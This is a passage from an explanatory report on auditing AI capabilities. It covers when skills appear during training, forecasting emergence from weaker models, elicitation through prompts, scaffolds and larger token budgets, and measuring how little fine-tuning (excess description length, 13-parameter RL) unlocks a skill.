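- "Overprompting" exaggerated the colour, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- A "latent intervention" changed the model's internal activations, by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as blue.

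With plain prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps onward. So in the runs where plain prompts eventually worked, the model had already had the skill for about 2,000 steps.

None of the methods worked before this point, when the two workarounds began to work at about the same time. Park and colleagues conclude that the model acquired the skill quite suddenly at that point. A plot of colour accuracy against size accuracy revealed the moment, though the loss and accuracy curves did not. Early in training, the model answered the request with something close to a circle it had seen, such as a small red one. The plotted path then turned sharply towards the right combination.

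The rest of training seems to have connected the prompt to the skill. Park and colleagues took the part of a finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier checkpoints. If the finished model responded to plain prompts, this swap made the earlier checkpoints respond to them too, starting from about the checkpoint where the workarounds first worked.

The delay was much longer on photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with all women in hats left out. Latent interventions began to produce women in hats at around 500,000 steps, but plain prompts still did not after 2 million. An auditor who used only plain prompts would have missed the skill for three quarters of the run.

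Incomplete labels can also hide a skill. In another experiment, Park and colleagues left the word "red" out of half the training prompts for red triangles and then asked the model for a blue triangle. With plain prompts, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps, while overprompting worked after about 1,000 steps.

These are toy models with two or three concepts, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that generative models in general behave this way. Their workarounds also required knowing which concept to exaggerate, such as blue when the picture should be blue. An auditor with no particular skill in mind would not know what to exaggerate.

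In language models, the order can be reversed. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. They took checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open model, and gave each a little training in dialogue. They derived a vector for anger from the difference between each checkpoint's activations on angry and other scenarios. Adding the vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when its effect rose sharply, although the model could already express anger before then. Steering towards fear also worked fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and gave inconclusive results. ChatGPT scored the emotion in the outputs, so these timings are approximate.

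An auditor who uses only prompts or only internal interventions will conclude that some skills formed later than they did. *No Second Run* (2026) proposes scoring each checkpoint by its best result across several test protocols, and finds that the ranking of the protocols changes during training. It also compares how checkpoints rank before and after a short fine-tuning run. The rank correlation was 0.80 in one group of 13 checkpoints but 0.44 in another of 10, so a checkpoint with a mediocre score may outperform a higher-scoring one after fine-tuning.

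Some developers already fine-tune checkpoints before testing them. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which introduces an open model for mathematics and search, briefly fine-tuned each milestone checkpoint on the same examples. The score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 36% at the end of general pretraining to 74% at the end of the next stage. The last checkpoint had three passes through the examples instead of two, so the extra pass may explain part of the rise.

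### Forecasting a skill from weaker models

Fine-tuning can also produce a forecast. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that all perform at about chance on a task can reveal when stronger ones will succeed with ordinary prompts. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models beat chance, and that more examples let even weaker ones do so. Their method has six steps:

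1. Take checkpoints of a small model that perform at or near chance when prompted. Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters.
2. Fine-tune the checkpoints on the task in separate runs, with different amounts of data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data D, compare accuracy with the pretraining loss L of the checkpoint. Accuracy stays flat until the loss falls to some point E(D), the point of emergence, and then rises: accuracy = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where A is the slope and B is the floor.
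4. Fit a curve for how the point of emergence moves with the amount of data: E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. The same fitting procedure also sets A and B.
5. Set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The curve then gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.
6. Check the prediction on larger models, in this case with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that emergence occurs at a loss of 2.20 with 6,400 examples, 2.03 with 800 and 1.92 with 200. If α is 1, the curve reaches 1.63 at five examples, so a model should begin to succeed with a five-example prompt once its loss falls below 1.63. That loss is 0.29 lower than the one for 200 examples, a gap nearly three times the error of 0.1 that Snell and colleagues allowed for a successful prediction.

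They tested the method on four tasks, and all four predictions fell within 0.1. They then removed the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The table compares the training compute of the first model that succeeded with ordinary prompts to that of the weakest checkpoints that still gave a good forecast.

| Task | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked |
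|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from checkpoints weaker than these failed, some badly. On GSM8K, one forecast also narrowly missed between two that succeeded. A fourfold lead in compute is also short. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI has forecast a thousandfold ahead, but only on tasks that the smaller models could already partly do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also extrapolates to about four times the compute, by fitting the trend in measures that tend to rise with task accuracy on early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B.

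Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three sizes of LLaMA 2, they predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no LLaMA 2 model that large to test the prediction.

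Nobody knows exactly why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out a skill the weak model already has, or it may help the model learn a new one faster. Snell and colleagues leave the question open, as does a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). In either case, if a weak model succeeds after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the result is important to an auditor because anyone able to fine-tune the model could already get the skill from it.

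The forecasts may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method, since the test models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning on one task may help less with agents, whose work combines many skills.

### Forecasts from inside the model

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when a skill will arrive by monitoring an internal component that the skill depends on. The skill is induction, which means predicting "B" after "A" when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seed. When the head formed predicted when the skill arrived, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A rule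 based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. The method gave no false alarms on the first artificial language. On a second language, where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it gave false alarms for all ten of these models. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of the behaviour. The method applies only to named skills with known precursors, and Howe tested it only on small models. To use it for a skill such as finding software flaws, an auditor would first have to work out how models find them, which probably requires a model that already can.

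Models also tend to learn skills in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested 91 simple tasks on public checkpoints from four model families. The models learned copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, so a developer could notice if a new model was learning skills earlier than usual. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and capitalising it. Models usually learned these combined tasks no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned the combined task before at least one part. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a combined skill because the model seems to lack one of its parts.

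Liu and colleagues also estimated a checkpoint's score on a combined task without running that task, using the checkpoint's scores on tasks with similar internal representations. The estimates matched the real training curves fairly well, with an average R² of about 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match). The method can reduce testing, but finding a task's representation requires prompts that the model answers correctly, so it would not predict a skill that no available checkpoint has.

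*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) similarly reduces testing by using small predictors to estimate a checkpoint's benchmark performance. A predictor trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

### What an auditor can conclude from checkpoints

A skill found in one checkpoint may be weaker in a later one. Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost induction late in training. Scores also rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints for no obvious reason. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) steadies the scores by averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints or taking a majority vote of their answers. This helps auditors estimate when a skill formed, but they should still record any isolated success.

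Failure with plain prompts, even late in training, is weak evidence that a skill is still far off, as the women in hats example shows. Failure that persists after fine-tuning with several amounts of data is stronger evidence. But this probably holds for no more than a doubling of compute, because the fine-tuning forecasts on CommonsenseQA worked only up to 1.9 times the compute already used. The auditor would need to test again before training went much beyond that, regardless of the testing interval the developer has promised.

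Like tests of finished models, all of these methods require someone to specify the task first. An auditor could test every checkpoint on an archive of machine-written tasks to see when the model learned each skill the tasks measure. A skill that no task measures would be reflected only in the pretraining loss, which would barely change when the model learned it.

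## Drawing out skills with prompts, tools and more computation

When a model fails a task, the auditor has to work out whether it lacks the skill or the test was poor. The easiest way to check is to change the prompt, the tools, or the amount of text the model may write, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal more, but many users can't fine-tune the models they use, while almost all can change a prompt.

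### What each method changes

The simplest method is to put a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question, to show the model the format of the task and what counts as an answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a case from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. A few examples can't teach a model to understand language, so the smaller model must already have had much of the skill.

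An auditor can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, which revealed GPT-3's arithmetic ability, and then make the model reason for longer. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes a crude way to do this by adding "Wait," to the end of the model's output so that it continues. On a set of adversarial maths questions, later checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-32B needed less of this extra computation to reach a given number of correct answers, which suggests that more reasoning can partly make up for less training.

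Tools can take over steps that the model does badly. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes may still be able to choose the right calculation, and giving it a calculator reveals this skill. Tools also let a model act on the world. Davidson and colleagues describe a system built on GPT-4 that could search the web, run code and control laboratory equipment, and that synthesised several substances. A text-only test would not have revealed its ability to do this laboratory work.

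A scaffold can add planning, memory or a way to recover from mistakes. Tree of Thoughts, for example, was tested on a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model proposes several first steps and rates how promising each one looks, and an ordinary search program decides which to pursue. The scaffold can therefore abandon a bad first step that a model writing a single answer would have to commit to.

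*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training may not be able to replace a scaffold like this. A model that reasons only briefly can do only a limited number of computations in sequence, while a scaffold that runs a search can keep going. The argument depends on the assumption that some search problems, such as whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets, are too hard for circuits of a fixed depth. If so, a model and its scaffold may together have a skill that the model could never show alone. In the paper's experiments, "student" models did worse than scaffolded "teachers" of the same size, although larger students, longer reasoning or simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap.

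Sampling many answers brings out skills that a model shows only occasionally, but one of the answers then has to be chosen. A program can test each answer or pick the most common one, or another model can rate them. If the rater is a stronger model than the one being audited, some of the measured skill may come from the rater.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods improve scores on different tests, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues convert the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C and given the enhancement, then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score. The gain is C′ / C.

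Google's PaLM models provide an example. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and both models trained on 780 billion tokens, so

C = 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations

C′ = 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

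C′ / C ≈ 8.7.

The prompt therefore had about the same effect as multiplying the training compute by nine. This figure is rough because the definition assumes that every model makes the best use of its training compute, and two models of such different sizes can't both do so when trained on the same amount of text.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues sorted the known enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

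| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some maths tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
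| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. They took the results from other papers and did not have much confidence in any single figure. The gains were uneven. The tool-using model in the table did not get significantly better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting with more recent models. The comparison with training compute does not work for tasks that a model without tools cannot attempt, such as running a chemistry experiment.

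Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this improved results on three science and maths tests as much as using roughly 10 times the pretraining compute would have, based on comparisons such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. That figure includes the effect of extra training, so it does not measure elicitation alone.

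The gain can also disappear on other tasks. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared reasoning models with models given ordinary instruction training. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion, and took only a fifth of the compute to train. The reasoning models also wrote 7 to 15 times as much text as ordinary models of the same size.

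### How much a larger budget adds

An agent working on a long task with tools can use millions of tokens, and most tests limit how many it can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of raising this limit. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. When an attempt grew long, they replaced its older parts with a summary so that the model could continue. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most benchmarks an attempt succeeded if any answer was right.

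| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

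The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, and they note that another might have produced larger gains.

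On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. An auditor estimating what a real user could achieve should give the model this feedback only if the user would have it too.

The same token budget can also go to one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 41.7% of the questions in one long attempt, but 60.6% with the tokens split across ten attempts. On FrontierMath, the average gain from splitting was under 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse. An auditor who relies on many short attempts could miss a skill that needs a single long attempt.

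The budget matters especially in cybersecurity. AISI describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

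Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. It can also hide progress, since among models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster with the larger budget. AISI notes that until recently extra budget rarely changed the results, because many models soon got stuck. A limit that was high enough for an older model may therefore be too low for its successor.

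The remedy is to test at several token budgets and plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

### The claim that benchmarks miss 82%

*The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance* (2026) reports a much larger figure. Fowler, Smith and colleagues gave 21 models ten tries at each question in 16 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used the model with the highest average score as the baseline. The 82% is the share of that model's errors that would disappear if someone could choose the best answer from the whole group.

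They calculated this in three ways:

- Choosing the model most likely to succeed on each question removes 54% of the errors.
- Letting all 21 models answer once, with a perfect judge to choose among the answers, removes 66%.
- Letting all 21 models answer ten times, with the same judge, removes 82%.

The 82% therefore comes from choosing among 210 answers from 21 models, not from a skill hidden in one model. It also sounds larger than the improvement in average accuracy, which rose from 82.4% to 95.2%. Fowler and colleagues calculate the share of errors removed on each benchmark and then average the shares. A rise from 97.4% to 100% on one easy programming test counts as removing all the errors, while a rise from 40.8% to 74.2% on the much harder Terminal-Bench counts as removing 56%.

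According to the paper's table, the 82% result costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model, although the abstract presents these results as a comparison "at matched cost". The result also assumes a judge that is free and never wrong. Such a judge makes success almost automatic on multiple-choice questions. The paper reports 100% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, but if 21 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right more than 99% of the time.

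The study is still useful to auditors because it shows that different models solve different questions, so an auditor can't assume that a weaker model lacks every skill the leading model lacks. Someone with access to several models could also combine them. But to find out what repeated attempts add for one model, an auditor needs that model's own pass@k.

### How to run an elicitation experiment

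With so many methods available, two auditors can easily get different results from the same model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is meant to make the work more consistent. The researchers first establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They then look for obvious failures, such as a model misusing its tools, and try prompting methods and scaffolds that might help. They report the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't have to repeat them.

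Evaluators following the protocol also consider whose abilities the test should represent. A lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in expertise, elicitation skill and how much computation they can buy. A budget of 50 million tokens per task may be realistic for the group but not for the amateur.

The tasks used to develop a prompt or scaffold should be separate from those used for the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, suggests a three-way split:

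1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, usually 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, usually 20–30%, which the auditor doesn't look at until the tuning is finished.

Luck can look like successful elicitation if the auditor uses the same tasks to choose a prompt and to measure its score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and the auditor tries 30 prompts that make no difference. The best of the 30 scores will be about 72% on average. If the auditor then runs the winning prompt on new tasks, the score will fall to about 50%.

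This advice is hard to follow for a skill that an automated search has just found. Each task family in Automated Capability Discovery has only two versions of a task, which is too few to split. The auditor would first have to write more tasks of the same kind.

NAAIMES also recommends recording every setting the auditor tried, including rejected ones, and the reasons for the final choice. The record should also describe how the model runs, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different companies.

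Auditors should also record how much effort they spent, since AISI points out that readers can't tell from a pass rate alone how much more the model could do with further engineering. Suppose one team's score rises from 20% to 50% in the first week and to 51% in the second, while another team's rises from 20% to 35% and then to 51%. Both teams report 51%, but the second probably stopped too early. If auditors log the hours, the tokens and the score after each change, readers can see whether the score was still rising quickly when the work ended.

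### Why the gap never closes for good

Even a careful experiment tests only the methods that exist at the time. After the audit ends, people keep inventing prompts, tools and scaffolds that can draw more skill from the same weights. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, became far better at exploiting software flaws once a different team built a new scaffold.

Newer models can also build scaffolds for older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, improved somewhat with scaffolds it wrote for itself and much more with scaffolds written by stronger models. Each new generation of models could therefore raise the abilities of older models whose audits are already finished.

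Some of that improvement probably came from the scaffolds themselves. The best ones had the structure of the test tasks written into their code, and some used ordinary programs to work out answers, so it would be misleading to call all of the improvement a latent capability of the small model. But for someone worried about misuse, it matters little whether the skill is in the weights or the scaffold, as long as the two together can do the task.

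AISI lists several reasons to test a model again after its release, including new tools, longer context windows, new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways to elicit capabilities. Falling prices are another reason, because many users may later be able to afford a token budget that only a large laboratory can afford today.

Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin for such gains, but they could not say how much several enhancements would add when combined. Nobody can test a model with a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, so a negative result needs a date and a list of the methods tried.

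## How little fine-tuning it takes to unlock a skill

Fine-tuning can bring out skills that no prompt reveals, but because it changes the model's weights, it can also add new ones. Suppose two models each answer 5% of the questions on a test correctly, and both reach 70% after training on the same examples. One may have had the skill all along while the other learned it from the examples, and we couldn't tell which from their scores.

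Auditors need to know how much fine-tuning a skill takes because that affects who could unlock it. A latent skill may take only a few examples and little computing power, while a missing skill takes more data, which may be hard to find. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much fine-tuning has to change a model, on the theory that a very small change can bring out a skill but not build one.

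### Counting the weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained a few randomly chosen parameters (another word for weights) and left the rest of the model alone. The results are shares of a gap:

share recovered = (score after limited training − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before).

If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, limited training that brings it to 60% has recovered half the gap.

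Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Full fine-tuning can change billions. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across subjects, task formats and model families, and for reasoning models. Because the parameters were chosen at random, these counts are upper limits, and a better choice might need fewer.

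So few parameters can't store much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits, or about 25 letters of plain text. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is for facts learned across a whole model, but it is hard to see how a new skill could fit into so little space.

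Recovering 50% of the gap doesn't show that half of the skill was latent, because part of the gap may have nothing to do with the skill. Two of the models Zhou and colleagues tested often repeated the question instead of answering it, and a model that does this scores close to zero even if it has the skill. Fine-tuning a few parameters might be enough to make it answer.

Most people who fine-tune with few parameters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so the new matrix is W + AB. The rank is the number of columns in A, which equals the number of rows in B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In a study on the website of MATS, a research training programme, a rank-1 adapter on Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73–90% of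 the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave.

### Counting the bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much useful information a model takes in from its training examples. Its measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the loss on each right answer, which is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. A loss of 3 bits means a probability of 1 in 8, and a loss of 1 bit means 1 in 2.

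The loss is also the length of the shortest message that would tell someone with the same model what the answer is. Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical models and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she sends them one at a time:

1. Both models predict the answer to the next question. Alice sends the right answer in a code based on that prediction, at a cost equal to the loss.
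2. Both people train their models on the question and answer, so the models stay identical.
3. They go on to the next question. As the models improve, the messages get shorter.

The total cost is the sum of the losses on each example before the model trains on it. But some of this cost would remain even if both people had started with the finished model, because it still isn't certain of every answer. For n new questions of the same kind, the finished model would cost n times its average loss. EDL is the difference:

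EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on test questions. Training may go through the examples several times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum.

Suppose a model has losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits on four examples and finishes with a test loss of 0.4 bits. The losses sum to 5 bits, and the finished model would need 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 bits, so EDL is 3.4 bits. If the auditor adds 996 more examples with a loss of 0.4 bits each, the sum grows to 403.4 bits and the finished model's total to 400. EDL is still 3.4 bits because each extra example adds 0.4 bits to both totals.

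Suppose a second model's loss falls steadily from 3 to 0.4 over 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 1.7, so the sum is 1,700 bits and EDL is 1,700 − 400 = 1,300 bits. Both models started at a loss of 3 and finished at 0.4, but the second took in about 380 times as much information, so it probably had to learn the skill, while the first probably had it already.

EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a poor learning rate meant that the first model needed ten examples to make the progress it had made with one, the sum would be 50 bits over 40 examples. EDL would then be 34 bits instead of 3.4, even though the skill would be just as latent as before. EDL figures are therefore comparable only when the training procedure is the same.

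### How EDL can mislead

Donoway and colleagues use simple imaginary cases to show what EDL measures. In one, each label is picked at random from four equally likely options, so it takes 2 bits to encode. Training can't help the model predict new labels, even if it memorises every label it has seen. The total over 1,000 training examples is 2,000 bits, and the finished model would also need 2,000 bits for 1,000 new examples, so EDL is zero. An auditor can check a measurement by shuffling the labels and repeating the run. If EDL stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement.

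An EDL near zero can therefore mean either that the model already had the skill or that it learned nothing, so Donoway and colleagues look for an EDL that is small compared with the improvement in performance. Rare skills complicate this because EDL averages over the whole test set. If a skill matters for 1% of the test questions and reduces the loss by 2 bits on each, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits, so the test set has to concentrate on the skill being tested.

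Another error is to mistake learning the answer format for elicitation, since both make EDL per example fall. Suppose the examples all begin with "The answer is", and this adds 6 bits to the model's loss on the first example and nothing afterwards. EDL per example is then 6 bits after one example, 0.6 after ten and 0.06 after a hundred, even if the model hasn't become any better at finding answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

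One example can unlock a whole skill. Reasonable replies to the question "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a model that can add gives these three kinds of reply equal probability, an example with the answer "4" provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. That is enough to identify the kind of reply the auditor wants, and the model can then answer any other sum.

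A skill made of many separate ideas behaves differently. Suppose it has K ideas, each example shows one of them at random, and an idea the model hasn't met costs Δ extra bits. After n examples, the share of ideas still unseen is about e^(−n/K), which gives

EDL ≈ Δ × [K × (1 − e^(−n/K)) − n × e^(−n/K)].

The first term is the extra cost of the new ideas met during training, and the second is what the finished model would still pay on n new questions. With 100 ideas that cost 2 bits each, EDL per example compares with that of the latent skill above as follows:

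| Examples | Latent skill, bits per example | Skill made of 100 new ideas, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The figure only falls for the latent skill. For the new skill, it rises until the examples have covered most of the ideas, because each new example helps with a larger share of the test, and it falls once further examples become redundant. An auditor who tried only ten examples would have ranked the two skills in the wrong order.

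### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports results from real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a skill took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

Donoway and colleagues preview these experiments, which accompany their theory. They report that the patterns held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

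In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before measuring EDL on the target task. This turned the target from a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information the task required by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the related skill themselves, they knew the model had it, which is rarely possible with a skill from pretraining.

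The experiments also show that an adapter does worse than full fine-tuning when it has to hold too much information for its size. For teaching, this happened above about 1 bit per trainable parameter, which is not far from Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of what a parameter can store. For elicitation, it happened at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of these limits open.

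If the limits applied to the two invented skills, the latent skill (3.4 bits) would need between 34 and 340 parameters, and the taught skill (1,300 bits) would need up to about 1,300. The taught skill takes about 380 times as many bits but at most 40 times as many parameters, so a parameter count alone may separate elicitation from teaching less clearly than EDL does.

### Thirteen parameters

The smallest successful change so far used reinforcement learning (RL). *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school maths problems in GSM8K and reached 91% accuracy by changing 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 26 bytes.

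Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a Llama model with 8 billion. Morris and colleagues can train far fewer. They first break each weight matrix into its main directions, which stay fixed. A short list of trainable numbers then sets the strength of some fixed random changes along those directions, and many matrices share the same list. When all of them share it, the whole model can have a single trainable number.

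It is less clear how much the 13 parameters added. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text. Their results table lists 88.2% for the same model, taken from another group's evaluation, and 76.0% for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. The gain is about 15 points if the baseline is 76% and about 4 if it is 88.2%.

The gains on harder tests were larger. Training 13 parameters on difficult maths problems raised the average score over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, training 13 parameters raised the score from 30.0% to 54.5%. These baselines also come from the other group, so differences in how the two groups ran the tests may explain part of the gain.

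Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies worked solutions, did much worse than RL with so few parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while RL reached 91% and 95%. If the untrained model scored 88.2%, supervised training lowered its score. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a worked solution contains a lot besides the mathematics, such as its wording and layout, and that supervised training doesn't separate the parts that matter from the rest. In RL, the model writes its own solutions and is trained only on whether each final answer was right, which is much less information, but all of it concerns the task. The two methods also differed in who wrote the solutions, and the researchers accept that supervised training on the model's own output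 might behave differently.

Even a small change can take a lot of training to find. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 scored attempts. Those attempts provided up to 90,000 bits of right-or-wrong feedback to set 208 bits of parameters. An auditor who wants to know how easily someone else could unlock a skill should therefore count the attempts as well as the parameters.

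### Whether the result depends on the model

Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. Among models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen scored 74% and Llama 60% when 100 parameters were trained. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get within 5% of their best performance.

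One possible reason for Qwen's advantage is that it saw similar questions during pretraining. Morris and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, and they also suggest differences in architecture. There is some independent reason to suspect earlier exposure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) refers to evidence that Qwen models, unlike Llama models, improve on some benchmarks even when the rewards in RL are random and so can't teach any mathematics.

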